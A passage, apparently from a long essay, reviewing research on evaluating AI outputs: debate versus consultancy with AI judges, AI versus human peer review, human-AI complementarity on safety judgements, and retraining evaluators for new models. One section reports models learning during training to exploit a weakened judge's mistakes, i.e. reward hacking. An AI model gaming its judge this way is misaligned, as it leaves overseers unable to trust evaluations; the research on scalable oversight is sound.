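| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
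| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of the five code and logic pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. The researchers also count two successes out of three in mathematics. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. On the code problems, two independent consultants did no better than one, so the critic's benefit there didn't come only from extra computing.

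Consultancy is a weak baseline in mathematics, however, because the proposer's arguments lowered all three judges' scores. The gpt-oss judge scored 68.2 with consultancy and 74.6 with debate, but it would have scored 75.0 by reading only the answer and ignoring every argument. That pairing counts as a success only because debate avoided nearly all of that loss. The larger Qwen pairing's 14-point gain on code also came partly from the wording of the instructions, and it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

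Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful code pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking of their own when a critic was added. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had independently checked the answer in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

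A mistaken critic can mislead the judge. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The critic presumably errs on harder questions, which explains some of the difference, but the researchers suspect that much of the apparent judging is "rubber stamping". The judge and critic also come from the same model family, so they may overlook the same errors.

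The exchange of rebuttals was not worth its cost in these tests. On the three successful code and logic pairings, judges gave the same verdict with or without it in 94% to 99% of cases. One commenter said the method looked more like a grader with some extra help than like adversarial debate, which seems fair, since the critic is free to agree. The method is also practical, because a team can get the benefit with a single extra step. But the team would have to test the critic again for each new model, because a critic that reliably catches one model's errors may be no better than the judge at catching the next model's.

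These results come from fixed models. Training makes judging harder, because the models learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a judge's verdicts supplied the reward during training. The experimenters weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts stayed most reliable when one debater spoke, a second replied and the first answered back. They were less reliable when the debate ended after the reply, and least reliable with a single speaker. More reliable verdicts also led to more accurate answers.

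So a rejoinder can help during training, at least for a weak judge. The normal judge gained nothing from it in preliminary tests. With a single reply, the weakened judge was still much less robust than the normal one, so debate didn't make up for the ability the weakened judge had lost.

### When the AI reviewer outperforms the expert

Debate leaves the verdict to the evaluator. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, asked whether AI could take over more of an expert's work. They started with 134 reviews that paid specialists had written for 124 draft papers through rapidPeer, their Harvard institute's review service. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same drafts, and judges compared the human and AI reviews without knowing which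 was which.

King and Worthington run a reviewing service and study reviewing for a living, but their expectations of AI reviews were out of date. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, research on earlier models had led them to expect AI to win in some areas, some of the time, and King said they thought they would find a good justification for human reviewing. Three former editors of leading journals, who judged ten pairs of AI and human reviews, preferred the AI review 87% of the time. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, preferred it in every pair.

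Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges didn't have the original papers, so they may have rewarded the form of a review more than its scholarship. He also complains that nobody tested whether AI judges simply prefer AI prose. The 28 October version describes such a test, in which the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found that the AI made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. These checks partly address his objections, though ten pairs are still very few for the human comparison.

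The editors' own experience could have misled them too. In a human review, length and careful detail are signs that someone took the paper seriously. A model can produce both easily, so an editor who learned to value them in human reviews may give a model too much credit. Evidence of which reviews led to better papers would be more convincing, but King and Worthington say they didn't measure this. They also mention two other recent comparisons, which had mixed results. For 119 articles at BMJ Open, human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

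Counting errors gives a firmer answer. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers read medical papers with planted flaws and found 27% of them. Interia GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the papers from that study, and that even the weakest of 15 models found more than half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people because nobody told the 2008 reviewers to list every mistake, and many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection.

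AI checkers have improved so fast that experience with them soon goes out of date. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) planted errors in policy research and measured how many the best models detected. The first reasoning models, about 18 months before the paper, caught around 30%, and the best models in July 2026 caught 99%. An editor who gave up on a checker in early 2025 because it missed two errors out of three would be badly wrong about today's checkers. But each test paper had only one planted error, of a known type, and a high detection rate doesn't rule out many false alarms, which take an expert time to dismiss.

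King and Worthington also warn that AI reviewers favour conventional ideas and could make science more uniform. If one model rates a research plan as odd, all the others may too. Journals that dropped human reviews would also give young researchers less practice at reviewing, and would later have fewer experts who can check the AI.

AI can instead help people review. PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser* describes the Review Feedback Agent, which uses five language models to comment on reviews. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, and other experts who didn't know which reviewers had received help found the AI-assisted reviews clearer and more informative. The tool's comments are much closer to the prompt feedback that reviewers have always lacked. But a clearer review isn't necessarily more accurate, and a reviewer who accepts the suggestions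 without thinking may learn nothing.

### Combining people's verdicts with a model's

Even when a model is slightly better than people, people may catch some of its mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, many of them about AI safety, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was dangerous. The majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who always picked the right answer when the two differed would have scored 78.0%.

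Pairing a model with people was also more useful than pairing it with another model. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between people's errors and either model's. Always choosing the better answer from Sonnet and Gemini would have given 74.9%, less than doing the same with people and either model.

Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of help. One showed raters a model's three best answers in random order, with reasons. The other split each question into smaller parts and filled in the answers the model was confident about. The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

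| | No help | Three answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5 | 61.7 | 64.5 |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 | n/a |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2 | n/a | 21.8 |
| Detailed unsafe plans by agents | 89.7 | 81.2 | 84.9 |

With the subtasks, people caught about 40% fewer of Gemini's errors, and catching those errors is the main reason to have people there. They also missed more of the dangerous plans. A company that looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that the subtasks helped a little. The subtasks left people little to do. On one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the answers.

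The experiment didn't assign raters to these conditions in a way that could prove the help caused the decline. But the result fits Jain's experiment, in which people did better when they saw only search results than when they also saw the model's verdict. Help may work better if it gives people something to check without showing them the model's conclusion.

Collecting unaided human verdicts first and then choosing between them and the model's didn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, each with several rules for deciding whose answer to use. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below using whichever source was better. People could have corrected the answers to 12.7% of questions, but nobody has a dependable way to find those questions without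 already knowing the correct answers.

### Preparing evaluators for a new model

Scoring old evaluators on fresh outputs from the new model, where the correct answers are already known, is the most useful thing a company can do before relying on them. Years of service and a good record on the old model are poor substitutes. The test can be short. In eight hours, the minimum training for a new type of mammography, a grader could mark 80 answers at six minutes each. If half of the answers contained errors, the company could estimate the share of errors she catches to within about 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a grader who catches 80% from one who catches 40%, but not 70% from 60%.

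The main expense is finding 40 errors in a good model's work. The company can plant errors instead, as in the peer review study, but graders who find planted errors may still miss the model's own.

Giving graders the answers and explanations straight away would turn the test into practice with little extra effort. The evidence for this comes from the feedback studies and from the gains AI judges made when Singh retrained them, but none of those experiments involved experienced human graders after a change of model. Eight hours might be far too little. The benefit might also disappear within months, as it did for the reviewers who took the self-taught course, or when the next model is released.

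Graders should probably also write down their own verdict before they see a model's. Shi and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. If graders have an AI critic, the company should measure how often the critic is right about the new model's work, and how often graders correct it when it is wrong. Elasky's judges were all AI models, so we don't know whether a critic helps experienced people in the same way.

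Using a reliable outside check, such as a program's tests or the Lean proof checker, is usually a better use of resources than more evaluator training. Specialists can then spend their time on whether the tests cover enough and whether the theorem checked in Lean is the right one. An AI judge's verdicts still need the paired audits that Li recommends.

None of this shows how much better a veteran is than a capable newcomer who gets the same practice. If the difference is small, a company would do better to hire for subject knowledge and retrain everyone at each release, but if it is large, losing experienced evaluators between generations would hurt its evaluations.
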